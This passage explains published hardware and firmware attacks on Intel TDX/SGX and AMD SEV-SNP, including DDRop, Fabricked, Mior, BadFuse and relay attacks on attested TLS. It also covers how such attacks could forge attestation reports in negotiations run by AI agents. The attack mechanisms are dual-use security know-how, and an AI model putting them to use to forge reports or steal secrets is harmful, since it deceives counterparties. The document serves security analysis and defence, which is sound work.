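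### DDRop: writes that never arrive

Both WireTap and TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus, which made the attacks easier to notice. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an interposer that runs at DDR5's normal speed and takes minutes to install. Several of the researchers had worked on earlier attacks, among them Jo Van Bulck on Foreshadow, David Oswald on Plundervolt and Daniel Moghimi, now at Google, on Downfall.

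The parts cost $159 per system for someone who builds ten, excluding assembly labour and research. Later builders can skip most of the research because the team decided to release its board designs, controller software and attack code, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

DDRop discards data on its way to memory. The interposer makes the memory module reject a write and blocks notice of the rejection from reaching the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place, so when the processor next reads that address, it decrypts the old data and treats it as the latest.

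Intel had already acknowledged that its server enclaves do not guarantee that a memory read returns the latest data written, but DDRop was the first attack to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues took control of TDX by discarding writes to page tables. A page table maps the addresses a virtual machine uses to physical memory, so it determines which memory the machine can reach. The TDX module, Intel's trusted software, encrypts these tables so that the operator can't alter them. When it creates a new table, it first fills the page with empty entries. The attacker arranges for the page to hold suitable old data and discards the write that should clear it. The page then contains entries the attacker chose, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any address in the computer's memory. This step works every time and doesn't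 require a software bug in the victim's virtual machine.

### Switching on debug mode

In one demonstration, the researchers used this access to read another virtual machine's memory. TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor inspect a virtual machine. A flag in the virtual machine's control data determines whether this mode is on.

The attacker can write to this control data but doesn't know the victim's encryption key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to random-looking bits. Each attempt therefore has a 50% chance of turning the flag on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is about 97%. Once the flag is on, the hypervisor uses Intel's debugging functions to copy the victim's memory in plaintext. The attacker then restores the original control data, and the virtual machine keeps running with no sign of what happened.

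A counterparty who asks for a new report afterwards will correctly find that debugging is now off. In the inventor's case, the investor could wait until the agents had discussed the invention in detail, switch on debug mode, copy everything and switch it off again. The program would still delete its own copy as promised if the talks failed.

### Forging the launch measurement

De Meulemeester and colleagues also forged an attestation report without stealing a key. They attacked a virtual machine of their own, which they had launched with a program of their choice. The TDX module had recorded that program's measurement in the control data. Because the control data and the attacking virtual machine use the same encryption key, the researchers could write readable values to the control data instead of random bits. They replaced the measurement with that of a trusted program. When the virtual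 machine requested a report, the TDX module returned a valid one with the false measurement.

The seller could do this with the bid checker by launching a program that always answers yes, overwriting its measurement with the honest checker's, and passing on the buyer's nonce. Unlike a forger with a stolen PCK, the seller would have to produce each report on the server with the interposer. This would make the ability harder to sell to strangers, but it would hardly matter to a seller who wants to deceive only one buyer.

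Intel's cryptographic integrity mode stops an attacker from switching on a victim's debug mode, but not from forging a launch measurement. It adds a check code that depends on the encryption key, so the processor detects when one virtual machine tampers with another's data. The debug attack requires this kind of tampering, and the researchers demonstrated it only in the default mode, logical integrity. An attacker who forges a launch measurement tampers with their own virtual machine, under its own key, so the check code is correct and the forged measurement passes in this mode as well as in the default.

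The stronger mode doesn't protect the buyer of the company, who worries about a false report, and it doesn't do much for the inventor, who worries about secrecy. The inventor's software checks the attestation report before it sends the idea. An investor could launch a negotiating program with a back door, give it the honest program's measurement and wait for the idea to arrive. The stronger mode helps mainly when the idea has already gone to an honest virtual machine, because it stops an attacker from then using debug mode to get the idea out.

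DDRop also works against server SGX and SEV-SNP, since neither provides freshness. But De Meulemeester and colleagues present the forged measurement as a result for TDX, so that result is little evidence of whether a seller with an AMD DDR5 machine could forge a report the same way.

### Why the vendors are not fixing this

Intel and AMD have not disputed that these attacks work. The Battering RAM researchers contacted them in February 2025, more than seven months before publication. According to SecurityWeek, both companies responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models. Intel repeated this position after WireTap, and both companies maintained it after TEE.fail.

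The position is consistent with what the companies had published, but a $159 device that someone can install in minutes hardly fits AMD's 2020 description of such attacks as very complex.

The vendors rely on the operator for physical security, but Chuang and colleagues object that many blockchain networks use enclaves precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Neither side is wrong about its own system, but when such a network runs on the vendors' enclaves, nobody is guarding the memory bus.

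Guarding a data centre doesn't remove the risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to the racks, and suppliers who could fit an interposer before the server arrives. They also warn that governments could get access, as does KU Leuven (2025) in its announcement of Battering RAM. After a single visit to install DDRop's interposer, an attacker can run the rest of the attack in software. A negotiator who moves the talks to a neutral cloud company therefore still relies on its staff and suppliers.

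No software update can change the memory encryption of Intel's current processors, so the researchers have suggested ways to limit the damage. SecurityWeek's report on WireTap lists several:

- Programmers could add random data to each encrypted block, much as *Cipherfix* does. This would protect a signing key from WireTap and TEE.fail, but it would not stop DDRop from forging a measurement, because that attack doesn't depend on recognising ciphertexts.
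- Intel could encrypt the signature inside a report. An observer who had learned $k$ would then lack the other number needed to calculate the key. But if any counterparty could decrypt the signature, a seller could pose as its own buyer and do so. The measure would need a trusted service to verify reports on everyone's behalf.
- Servers could insist on a faster memory bus, which cheap recording equipment can't follow. This might have made WireTap and TEE.fail more expensive, but DDRop's interposer already runs at full speed.

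After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began checking whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors. These measures deal more directly with a seller who has the server at home, but they don't repair the memory encryption.

### Has anyone used these attacks?

In October 2025, TEE.fail reported no known use of its attack in the wild. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues still called DDRop a "research attack" and advised owners of ordinary laptops and phones not to worry.

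This is only slightly reassuring, because a victim would have trouble finding out. A report signed with a stolen key has a valid signature, and KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A thief who had Secret Network's master key could read its contracts for years without changing anything on the blockchain. If a forger used a false report to get money, though, the victim might eventually discover that the rival bid or the stored files did not exist. The lack of such a scandal suggests that large-scale forgery was not common by late 2025, but a buyer can't infer much from it about one seller with an unusually strong reason to cheat.

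A buyer who wants to know what a particular seller could do needs to consider its hardware as well as its motives. The four attacks differ in the machines they work on and in whether the forger can later do without the interposer:

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the interposer does | Main results | Where the attacker can forge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses | Reads SGX enclaves; hides an altered program behind an old measurement on SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP: on the server with the interposer |
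| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Takes an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes | SGX: on any computer, even after removing the interposer |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Takes Intel's PCK from a machine with trusted status; takes application keys from SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX and TDX: on any computer, even after removing the interposer |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Forges a TDX launch measurement in both integrity modes; switches on debug mode in the default mode only | TDX: on the server with the interposer |

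## 2026: attestation reports forged with software alone

Intel and AMD leave the memory-bus attacks unfixed because the attacks require physical access. AMD can't dismiss software attacks on the same grounds, since its threat model for SEV-SNP assumes that the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware are malicious. Between October 2025 and November 2026, a group at ETH Zurich published four attacks that forged AMD attestation reports with software. In May 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported extracting the secret from which one generation of AMD chips derives its signing keys. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for the ETH Zurich attacks, but no update can replace a stolen secret of this kind.

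### The table that records who owns each page

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. When a processor core or a plug-in device tries to access a page, the hardware looks up the page's owner and blocks the access if it isn't allowed. SEV-SNP's memory encryption can't detect altered or outdated data, so this table is the main thing that stops the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential virtual machine.

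Attestation depends on the table too. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST* that the Secure Processor keeps a page of control data for each virtual machine. The page contains the measurement and the settings from launch, including whether the hypervisor may use debugging commands. The Secure Processor encrypts the page with its own key but stores it in ordinary memory, where only the table prevents the hypervisor from changing it. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the Secure Processor takes the measurement from this page and signs it.

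AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory as well, so some of its entries have to protect the table itself. Until the Secure Processor has written those entries during start-up, the table can't protect anything, and the chip needs some other way to keep the main cores out of it.

No later step corrects a mistake made here. If the table's own entries are missing, the hypervisor can rewrite the table, give itself access to the control data and change a measurement. The Secure Processor will then sign the false measurement with its genuine key.

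### RMPocalypse and Fabricked

In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found a gap in the protection during start-up that let the main cores control part of the table's initial contents. They used it to fake attestation, switch on debugging in virtual machines that didn't allow it, restore old register contents and inject code. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes the flaw as a race condition, an error whose outcome depends on which of two components acts first. The attack affects every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5.

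*RMPocalypse* interferes with the table directly, whereas *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, stops the Secure Processor's writes from reaching it. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether the network sends each memory request to the memory modules or to a device, such as a graphics card.

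When the server starts, the Secure Processor sets the rules for memory. It then starts a main core to run the BIOS, the start-up firmware that comes with the motherboard, and the BIOS sets the rules for devices. Schlüter and colleagues discovered that if an address matches both a memory rule and a device rule, the request goes to the device. The device rules can therefore be used in an attack, even though SEV-SNP keeps nothing important on devices. A malicious BIOS can assign the table's addresses to a device, so that the Secure Processor's writes go there and the table keeps the zeros it started with.

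Schlüter and colleagues used the unfinished table to forge attestation reports and enable debugging on a running virtual machine. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeded every time. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS but no physical access. Nothing verifies the BIOS on these servers, and SEV-SNP still switched on after the researchers installed a modified one. The attestation report doesn't cover the host's BIOS either, because SEV-SNP is supposed to be secure whatever the BIOS does.

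The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD released corrected firmware for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, and announced the flaw on 14 April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to Secure Processor firmware that did not check that the routing settings were locked. It also gives the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each processor series, which is version 5 for the newest, the EPYC 9005 series.

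### BreakFAST: an attack after a correct start

The hypervisor can carry out BreakFAST while the server is running normally, so a careful start-up doesn't protect against it. AMD's chips contain small control units that manage functions such as power. The hypervisor can choose the addresses where these units appear, but it lacks the privileges to change their important settings. The Secure Processor has those privileges, and it moves and copies memory pages at the hypervisor's request.

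Giersfeld and colleagues placed a control unit's address on top of an ordinary memory page, then had the Secure Processor write to that page, so the write went to the control unit. They used a series of these writes to switch off the check that keeps plug-in devices out of protected memory. A device under the hypervisor's control could then read and change any confidential virtual machine. They forged attestation and enabled debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors in 1 to 25 milliseconds, with no failures.

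Even if the buyer's expert watched the server start up correctly, the seller could forge the report afterwards. AMD heard about BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and published a bulletin in May 2026. The fixes are in the firmware packages it supplies to server makers.

### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

In November 2026 the ETH Zurich group disclosed another attack on the start-up process. The attack, described on the group's website in XCA's *Mior* (2026), redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card, which has its own memory and so can return the values if the Secure Processor reads them back to check them, as they believe it does. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table remains empty, including the entry that protects the table.

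The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the researchers enabled debugging on a confidential virtual machine that didn't allow it, then used the Secure Processor's debugging commands to read and write the virtual machine's protected memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless program.

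The attack in the first test could expose an inventor's secrets. Copying the measurement would let a seller pass off a dishonest bid checker as the honest one. BadRAM also made this possible.

A thousand consecutive successes are unlikely to be luck, but they all came from one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors potentially affected, but they had no setup for modifying the BIOS on those machines. Ciphertext Hiding, AMD's defence against a hypervisor that reads encrypted memory, was on during both tests and didn't prevent either from succeeding.

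Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a PCIe device (a plug-in card), such as a graphics card. A seller with its own server controls the first two and can buy the card, though a server that runs AI agents probably already has one.

AMD's corrected firmware for the Secure Processor is dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to supply server makers with platform firmware for Mior in December, and customers have to get the BIOS update from the server makers. An honest seller might therefore have had no complete update to install in early December. A buyer who had followed AMD's advice on Fabricked wasn't protected either, because the Fabricked fix doesn't close the separate flaw that Mior exploits.

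### Attacks that leave the measurement alone

An attacker who can alter an honest program after it starts doesn't need to forge a measurement. In January 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* how a hypervisor could change a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, the register a program uses to find its temporary data and the place to continue after a subroutine. If the pointer is wrong, the program may use the wrong data or jump to instructions the attacker chose. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page reports that the flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and lets an attacker run code inside the virtual machine.

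StackWarp changes a program while it is running, so the report's measurement still matches the program that was started. A seller who gained full control of the bid checker this way could have it request a report with a false "yes" but a genuine signature and measurement. AMD has issued an update that raises the version number in the report, so a buyer can refuse machines that lack the update.

Schlüter and Shinde, in *STALEUS*, also attacked virtual machines that had already passed attestation. Normally the Secure Processor reads the latest data even if a main core has cached it but not yet written it to memory. Staleus changes a setting so that the Secure Processor ignores the caches and reads an older value. The researchers used the mismatch to replace a virtual machine's control data. They then enabled debugging, injected code and made the Linux kernel's random numbers less random. If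 a bid checker generated its signing key from such numbers, the seller might be able to guess the key. AMD published its bulletin on Staleus in June 2026.

Skyfall reads secrets but doesn't change memory or forge reports. If a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor may leave some of the machine's saved register values in its cache. The cache uses a short hash of each address to find data quickly. *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as the secret's address and recover the secret through timing flaws that AMD disclosed in 2025.

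The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had modified its operating system to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could find the right moment by stepping through the program. A seller might use Skyfall to steal a bid checker's private signing key, as with CipherLeaks. AMD's corrected microcode is dated 12 August 2026, and AMD planned to send the platform firmware to server makers in November.

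Researchers at the University of Lübeck disclosed TDXdown, an attack on Intel's TDX, in October 2024. A hypervisor that can interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction can follow the program's path and may learn its secrets. TDX includes a defence against this, but SecurityWeek reports that TDXdown bypassed it and, combined with another flaw called StumbleStepping, allowed the researchers to recover ECDSA keys. These weren't Intel's attestation keys. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes one from May 2026 about TDXRay, other researchers' side-channel analysis of TDX with real-world workloads.

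TDXdown threatens a program's secrets rather than its attestation report, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that TDX is safer than SEV-SNP against forgery by software. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel's chips when they began work on Fabricked, but found that Intel's method of checking its internal network was proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published more documentation and code. Researchers may have found more flaws in AMD's design partly because they could study it.

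### How AMD's signing key depends on a seed

All the attacks on AMD so far leave the chip's signing key inside the Secure Processor. An attacker who obtains the secret from which that key is derived doesn't need to get the Secure Processor to sign a false report.

AMD's older enclaves signed reports with one permanent key per chip. An attacker could install outdated firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and use it to sign reports that claimed any firmware version. For SEV-SNP, AMD replaced this key with the VCEK, a signing key that changes with every firmware update. The chip calculates it from a 256-bit root seed $R$ stored in fuses, which are tiny components that can change from 0 to 1 but not back.

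When the chip powers on, its boot ROM, a small program that AMD builds into the silicon, reads the seed and hashes it repeatedly:

$$s_{255} = R, \qquad s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $v$ is the firmware's version number, from 0 to 255. The firmware receives a value derived from $s_v$, and the boot ROM blocks the seed from being read again until the next power-on. Version 5 gets a value hashed 250 times and version 4 gets one hashed 251 times, so version 5 can calculate version 4's value with one more hash, but version 4 can't reverse the hash to get version 5's. The chip has similar chains for other firmware and for the processor's microcode, so the final key depends on several version numbers.

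A buyer who insists on version 5 is therefore safe from an attacker who has extracted every secret version 4 can access. But someone who has $R$ can calculate the key for any version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet.

### From the 2021 voltage glitch to BadFuse

Robert Buhren, Hans-Niklas Jacob and colleagues had already extracted such seeds in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021). They briefly disturbed the Secure Processor's voltage while it checked its firmware's signature, which made it accept firmware that AMD hadn't signed. They obtained the seed by giving their firmware the highest possible version number. The method worked on Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors. Zen 3 includes EPYC Milan (the EPYC 7003 series), the first series to support SEV-SNP.

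An attacker normally has to open the server's case to do this, but a skilled seller with its own Milan server could in principle have forged reports this way since 2021.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by Muyan Shen and Yu Qin, describes attacks that don't require opening the case. Their attack on Milan begins with MilanLaunchy, which runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor. AMD's signature on Milan's encrypted firmware covers the encrypted file, not the program that results from decrypting it. Someone who substitutes a different decryption key can therefore change the program without invalidating the signature.

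AMD responded to this flaw in 2021 by ending its distribution of encrypted firmware and raising the version number. Milan doesn't prevent an operator from reloading the old firmware, but until 2026 this seemed to give an attacker only the keys for the old version.

The second part, BadFuse, obtains the seed. Milan stops its firmware from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them. An attacker can set one bit to 1, restart the server and see whether its signing key has changed. The key changes only if the bit was 0. Repeating this reveals all 256 bits. In another method, Shen and Qin made the chip accept firmware signed with their own key and marked with version 255.

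Testing the seed's bits one by one leaves them all set to 1, so the chip's own reports no longer match AMD's certificates. This matters little to a forger, who can use a copy of the original seed to sign matching reports on any computer.

### Can an update repair Milan?

Shen and Qin told AMD about BadFuse on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert didn't believe any action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits an old flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) likewise describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware, but it doesn't mention the seed.

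BadFuse first needs a way to run code on the Secure Processor, as AMD says. But the operator decides which firmware to load, and an operator who wants to forge reports will choose the old version. The 2021 fix protected counterparties only because old firmware couldn't produce the new version's key, and BadFuse defeats that protection.

A further update can't fix the problem, because AMD can't change the boot ROM in existing chips and any new firmware version would get its key from the same seed. Shen and Qin propose remedies including write protection for the fuses and keys that depend on the firmware's actual contents. Most of these would require a different boot ROM or different hardware, and none would help if somebody has already copied the seed.

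The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it isn't clear whether the fuses in newer chips have the same weakness. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that a physical attack might let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor of newer chips too. AMD fixed that flaw even though it was outside the threat model. A similar flaw might be a first step towards obtaining the seeds of those chips if their fuses are writable.

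### What the version number can tell a buyer

A buyer can guard against Fabricked by refusing a report from an EPYC 9005 server whose firmware is older than version 5. The seller can't raise the version number in an old report without invalidating its signature, and can't make a new signature because unpatched firmware doesn't have the key for version 5. AMD sometimes marks a fix with a separate bit in the report instead, as it did for the physical attack it disclosed in August 2026.

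Like Intel's UpToDate, these version numbers cover only flaws the vendor has fixed. In October 2025, AMD already had the researchers' reports on Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, but none of the three was public. Even a buyer who demanded the latest firmware that month would have accepted a report forged with Fabricked, because the first fix came out in late November.

With a stolen Milan seed, a forger can enter the latest version number in a report, set any bit that marks a fix, add the buyer's nonce and sign with the matching key. The fixes for Fabricked and RMPocalypse on Milan therefore lose much of their value to a remote buyer, who can't tell a repaired machine's report from a forged one.

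The forger can't hide the type of chip, however, because AMD's certificates show that a report comes from Milan. If the seller had control of the server, the buyer should give such a report no more weight than the seller's word and ask for the check to be run again on a newer, fully patched processor. An honest seller with a Milan server has no way to prove that the seed is still secret, and may not even know whether it is, because a previous owner could have copied it before selling the server.

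## Who stands behind a valid report: vendor keys, revocation and location

A seller with a Milan server can't prove that nobody has copied the processor's seed, so the buyer has to rely on what AMD says about that processor. Every other attestation report also depends on a vendor's keys, records and judgement. The buyer can ask for further evidence, such as which building the machine is in, but each extra check means trusting somebody else as well.

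### What the buyer takes on trust from the vendor

According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP has to believe that AMD has not built a back door into the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, that its Secure Processor firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its certificate service hands out authentic certificates. They describe this as "concentrated trust in one" company, in exchange for not having to trust most of the cloud's software and staff.

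The vendor's root key matters most because somebody who has it could certify a signing key for a chip that never existed, while the attacks described so far all needed at least one real chip. A vendor may not need its root key to forge a report. Sakurai explains that the vendor can certify a chip's signing key because it already knows that key or the secret behind it. An employee with access to either could sign as the seller's chip without touching the server.

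The vendor also decides what counts as up to date. Intel's verifier returned UpToDate for the machine attacked in TEE.fail, and AMD's expert saw no need to act on BadFuse. A trusted status covers the risks the vendor has agreed to address, which may not be the ones that worry the buyer.

A court or security agency might also order a vendor to hand over a chip's secrets or certify a false key, and forbid it to tell anyone. The engineer at Ritual who raised a similar possibility called it speculative, and the buyer of an ordinary $40 million company can probably ignore it. A European defence ministry negotiating with an American supplier has more reason to care, since Intel and AMD are both American. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has related doubts. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) quotes its spokesperson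 Carina Hilt as saying that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" and doesn't remove the dependence on other services, such as key management.

### Revocation needs somebody to report the theft

A vendor that learns of a stolen key can revoke the chip's certificate by adding it to a published list. A buyer whose verifier downloads the current list will then reject every report signed with that key, wherever it was signed. This would stop the broker who sells forged reports to fifty companies, at least until he extracts a key from another chip.

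A vendor can't revoke a stolen key if it doesn't know about the theft. Here the thief is the chip's owner, who has no reason to report it. The buyer can check the report on its own computer, so Intel may never see it. If a chip isn't on the revocation list, the buyer learns only that the vendor hasn't revoked it.

Even a reported theft takes time to reach the list. Sakurai points out that somebody must first inform the vendor, which may then be slow to act. Revocation is also poorly suited to a flaw like the one in Milan. Revoking one chip's certificate does nothing about the other chips whose seeds an operator could extract, while revoking AMD's intermediate key for the whole family would cut off every honestly run Milan server.

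### Intel ends SGX

A vendor can also drop the technology. In October 2026 Intel announced that its Xeon processors code-named Diamond Rapids will be the last to support SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. Roach (2026) reports in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* that Diamond Rapids is due in 2027.

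Negotiators therefore have several years to adapt, but they will no longer be able to isolate a small bid checker without an operating system around it. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), writes that organisations using SGX to check particular software components will have to rethink their designs. Intel has published advice on moving to TDX, but no automatic replacement exists.

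The decision affects TDX too, because two SGX enclaves currently sign its reports. On processors without SGX, Intel will presumably have to move the signing elsewhere. That might be an improvement, since TEE.fail extracted the PCK from one of those enclaves. But buyers would depend on a new design that outside researchers have had little time to attack.

A contract can also outlast the vendor's support for the product. Suppose the sale agreement lets the buyer sue for ten years if the rival bid turns out to be false. By 2036 Intel may have stopped supporting the seller's server and stopped publishing records about it. The buyer should save the certificates and revocation list with the report, so that an expert can still check the signature if the case goes to court.

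### A genuine report from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine report from one machine as if it came from another. Suppose an investor runs the honest negotiating program on one machine and a spying program on another. The inventor's software connects to the spying program and sends it a nonce. The spying program passes the nonce to the honest one, receives a genuine report and forwards it. The inventor's software finds that the nonce and measurement are correct, and sends the idea to the spying program.

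A relay attack wouldn't help the seller fake a rival bid. The honest bid checker writes its own answer into the report, so if there is no bid, the answer is no wherever the report is sent. Relay attacks mainly threaten claims about secrecy, where the other side is about to send something valuable.

The usual defence is attested TLS. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In an opening exchange called the handshake, the two computers agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which should show that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. To do this, the report must contain something that ties it to that particular connection.

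In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of doing this during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks.

| Method | What ties the report to the connection | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI, at first |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | – |
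| 3 | An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's opening message | – |
| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | The attestation nonce and the early exporter | – |
| 6 | The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | The attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter | A draft internet standard |

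None of the seven stopped relay attacks. A nonce alone fails because the spying program can pass it on. The server's public key is harder to get around because the spying program needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. If it has that key, it can present the honest program's report as its own.

In all seven methods, the enclave produces its report before the handshake is over, when the server hasn't yet proved its identity. The keys that will encrypt the inventor's data depend on later messages, so the report can't be tied to them.

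### How serious is the flaw?

For products that use the server's public key, the attacker must first obtain a private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, describes an attacker who may be able to extract the temporary key used in the handshake. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker who can already read all of the enclave's memory gains little from a relay attack.

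But the key can leak without anyone breaking the enclave. Someone outside may have supplied it to the program, or the program may have a bug. Sardar and colleagues also mention poor random numbers. These can let an attacker guess the key. A virtual machine restored from an old copy may generate the same key twice, and some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

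The flaw in Cocos AI has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion, because the scoring system gives more weight to attacks that work over a network. TEE.fail, which let researchers sign any Intel report, has no score.

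Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* to headlines that called the technology's core trust mechanism broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right, but the distinction is little help to an inventor whose idea has gone to the wrong machine.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. According to Sardar, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks. By September 2026, Privasys had moved its software to a different method and the Confidential Computing Consortium had archived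 its vulnerable code, but Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

Sardar distinguishes relay attacks from diversion attacks, in which the connection goes to a different machine that runs an identical enclave. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, this can happen because the enclave may have no ordinary certificate to identify it and because its measurement doesn't include the server's name. A diverted inventor still reaches the honest program, so the idea is safe unless the new machine is somewhere the investor can attach an interposer.

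### What the standards group is doing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standard, has a working group on attested connections. The group's charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, commits it to involving researchers in formal analysis while it writes the specification. At an IETF meeting in March 2026, the chairs said they would judge proposals against a set of use cases once the group had adopted one. The adopted document, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, edited by Mihalcea (2026), came out in July. It says reports should be tied to the specific connection, to stop relay attacks, and to the machine's identifier, to stop diversion.

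The group has not yet settled on a protocol. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the report after the handshake. By then the two ends share secrets that depend on the whole exchange, and the enclave can put a value derived from them into its report. A spying program in the middle has separate connections to the inventor and the honest program. These produce different values, so a report forwarded from one connection doesn't match the other.

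In August, Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) were still revising *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, which proposes attestation during the handshake. Sardar objects that long connections need fresh reports later anyway, so an extra one during the handshake adds complexity for no benefit. The two proposals share four authors, so the two sides are less separate than they may appear.

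Others are trying to protect existing services without waiting for the standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes one such system, TLSLatch. It attests that the server's temporary share of the connection's secret comes from inside the enclave, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

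But a better connection doesn't protect the inventor from a forged report. An investor with a stolen PCK can write whatever value the inventor's software expects into the report. To guard against that, the inventor has to know whose machine signed it.

### Tying a report to a place

Proof of cloud is meant to show that an enclave runs in a known company's data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposed doing this with a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs records of a machine's state. Many cloud companies provide a software version, called a virtual TPM. As Sakurai describes the protocol, the enclave's report authenticates the virtual TPM's signing key, and the cloud company certifies that the TPM is one of its own. Some variants add a signature from a physical TPM in the server.

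The report and the TPM must belong to the same machine. If only a TDX report connects them, a seller with a stolen PCK could rent a cloud server and put the server's TPM key in a forged report, much as the TEE.fail researchers borrowed an Nvidia attestation. The cloud company's certificate would be genuine, but the seller's program would be running at home. The buyer also needs to know who controls the TPM's keys, a question Sardar (2025) asked about Microsoft Azure's virtual TPMs. If the cloud company holds the seed and signs the certificate, the buyer has to trust the company's claims about itself.

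A list of approved processors closes the gap that borrowed TPM evidence leaves. Each server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in Intel's certificate for the PCK and in AMD's attestation report. The buyer lists the identifiers of machines known to be in secure buildings and accepts no others. A seller can still steal the key from its own server, but Intel's certificate ties that key to a processor that isn't on the list.

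The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a signed registry that records where processors are located. Its members can add entries but can't change old ones undetected. Sakurai reports that registering a machine requires costly evidence, such as members physically witnessing it or radio tags that reveal tampering, followed by a majority vote. Sakurai is promoting a cheaper alternative, but the cost of registration also makes the registry useful to a buyer who doesn't trust any single member.

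### TEE Anchor

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, the organisation that manages a server vouches for it directly. The organisation checks the vendor's certificate or report, extracts the processor's identifier and signs a certificate that contains it. A buyer later verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. Sakurai chose the processor's identifier over its attestation key because the key changes with every security update, so the organisation would have to issue a new certificate each time.

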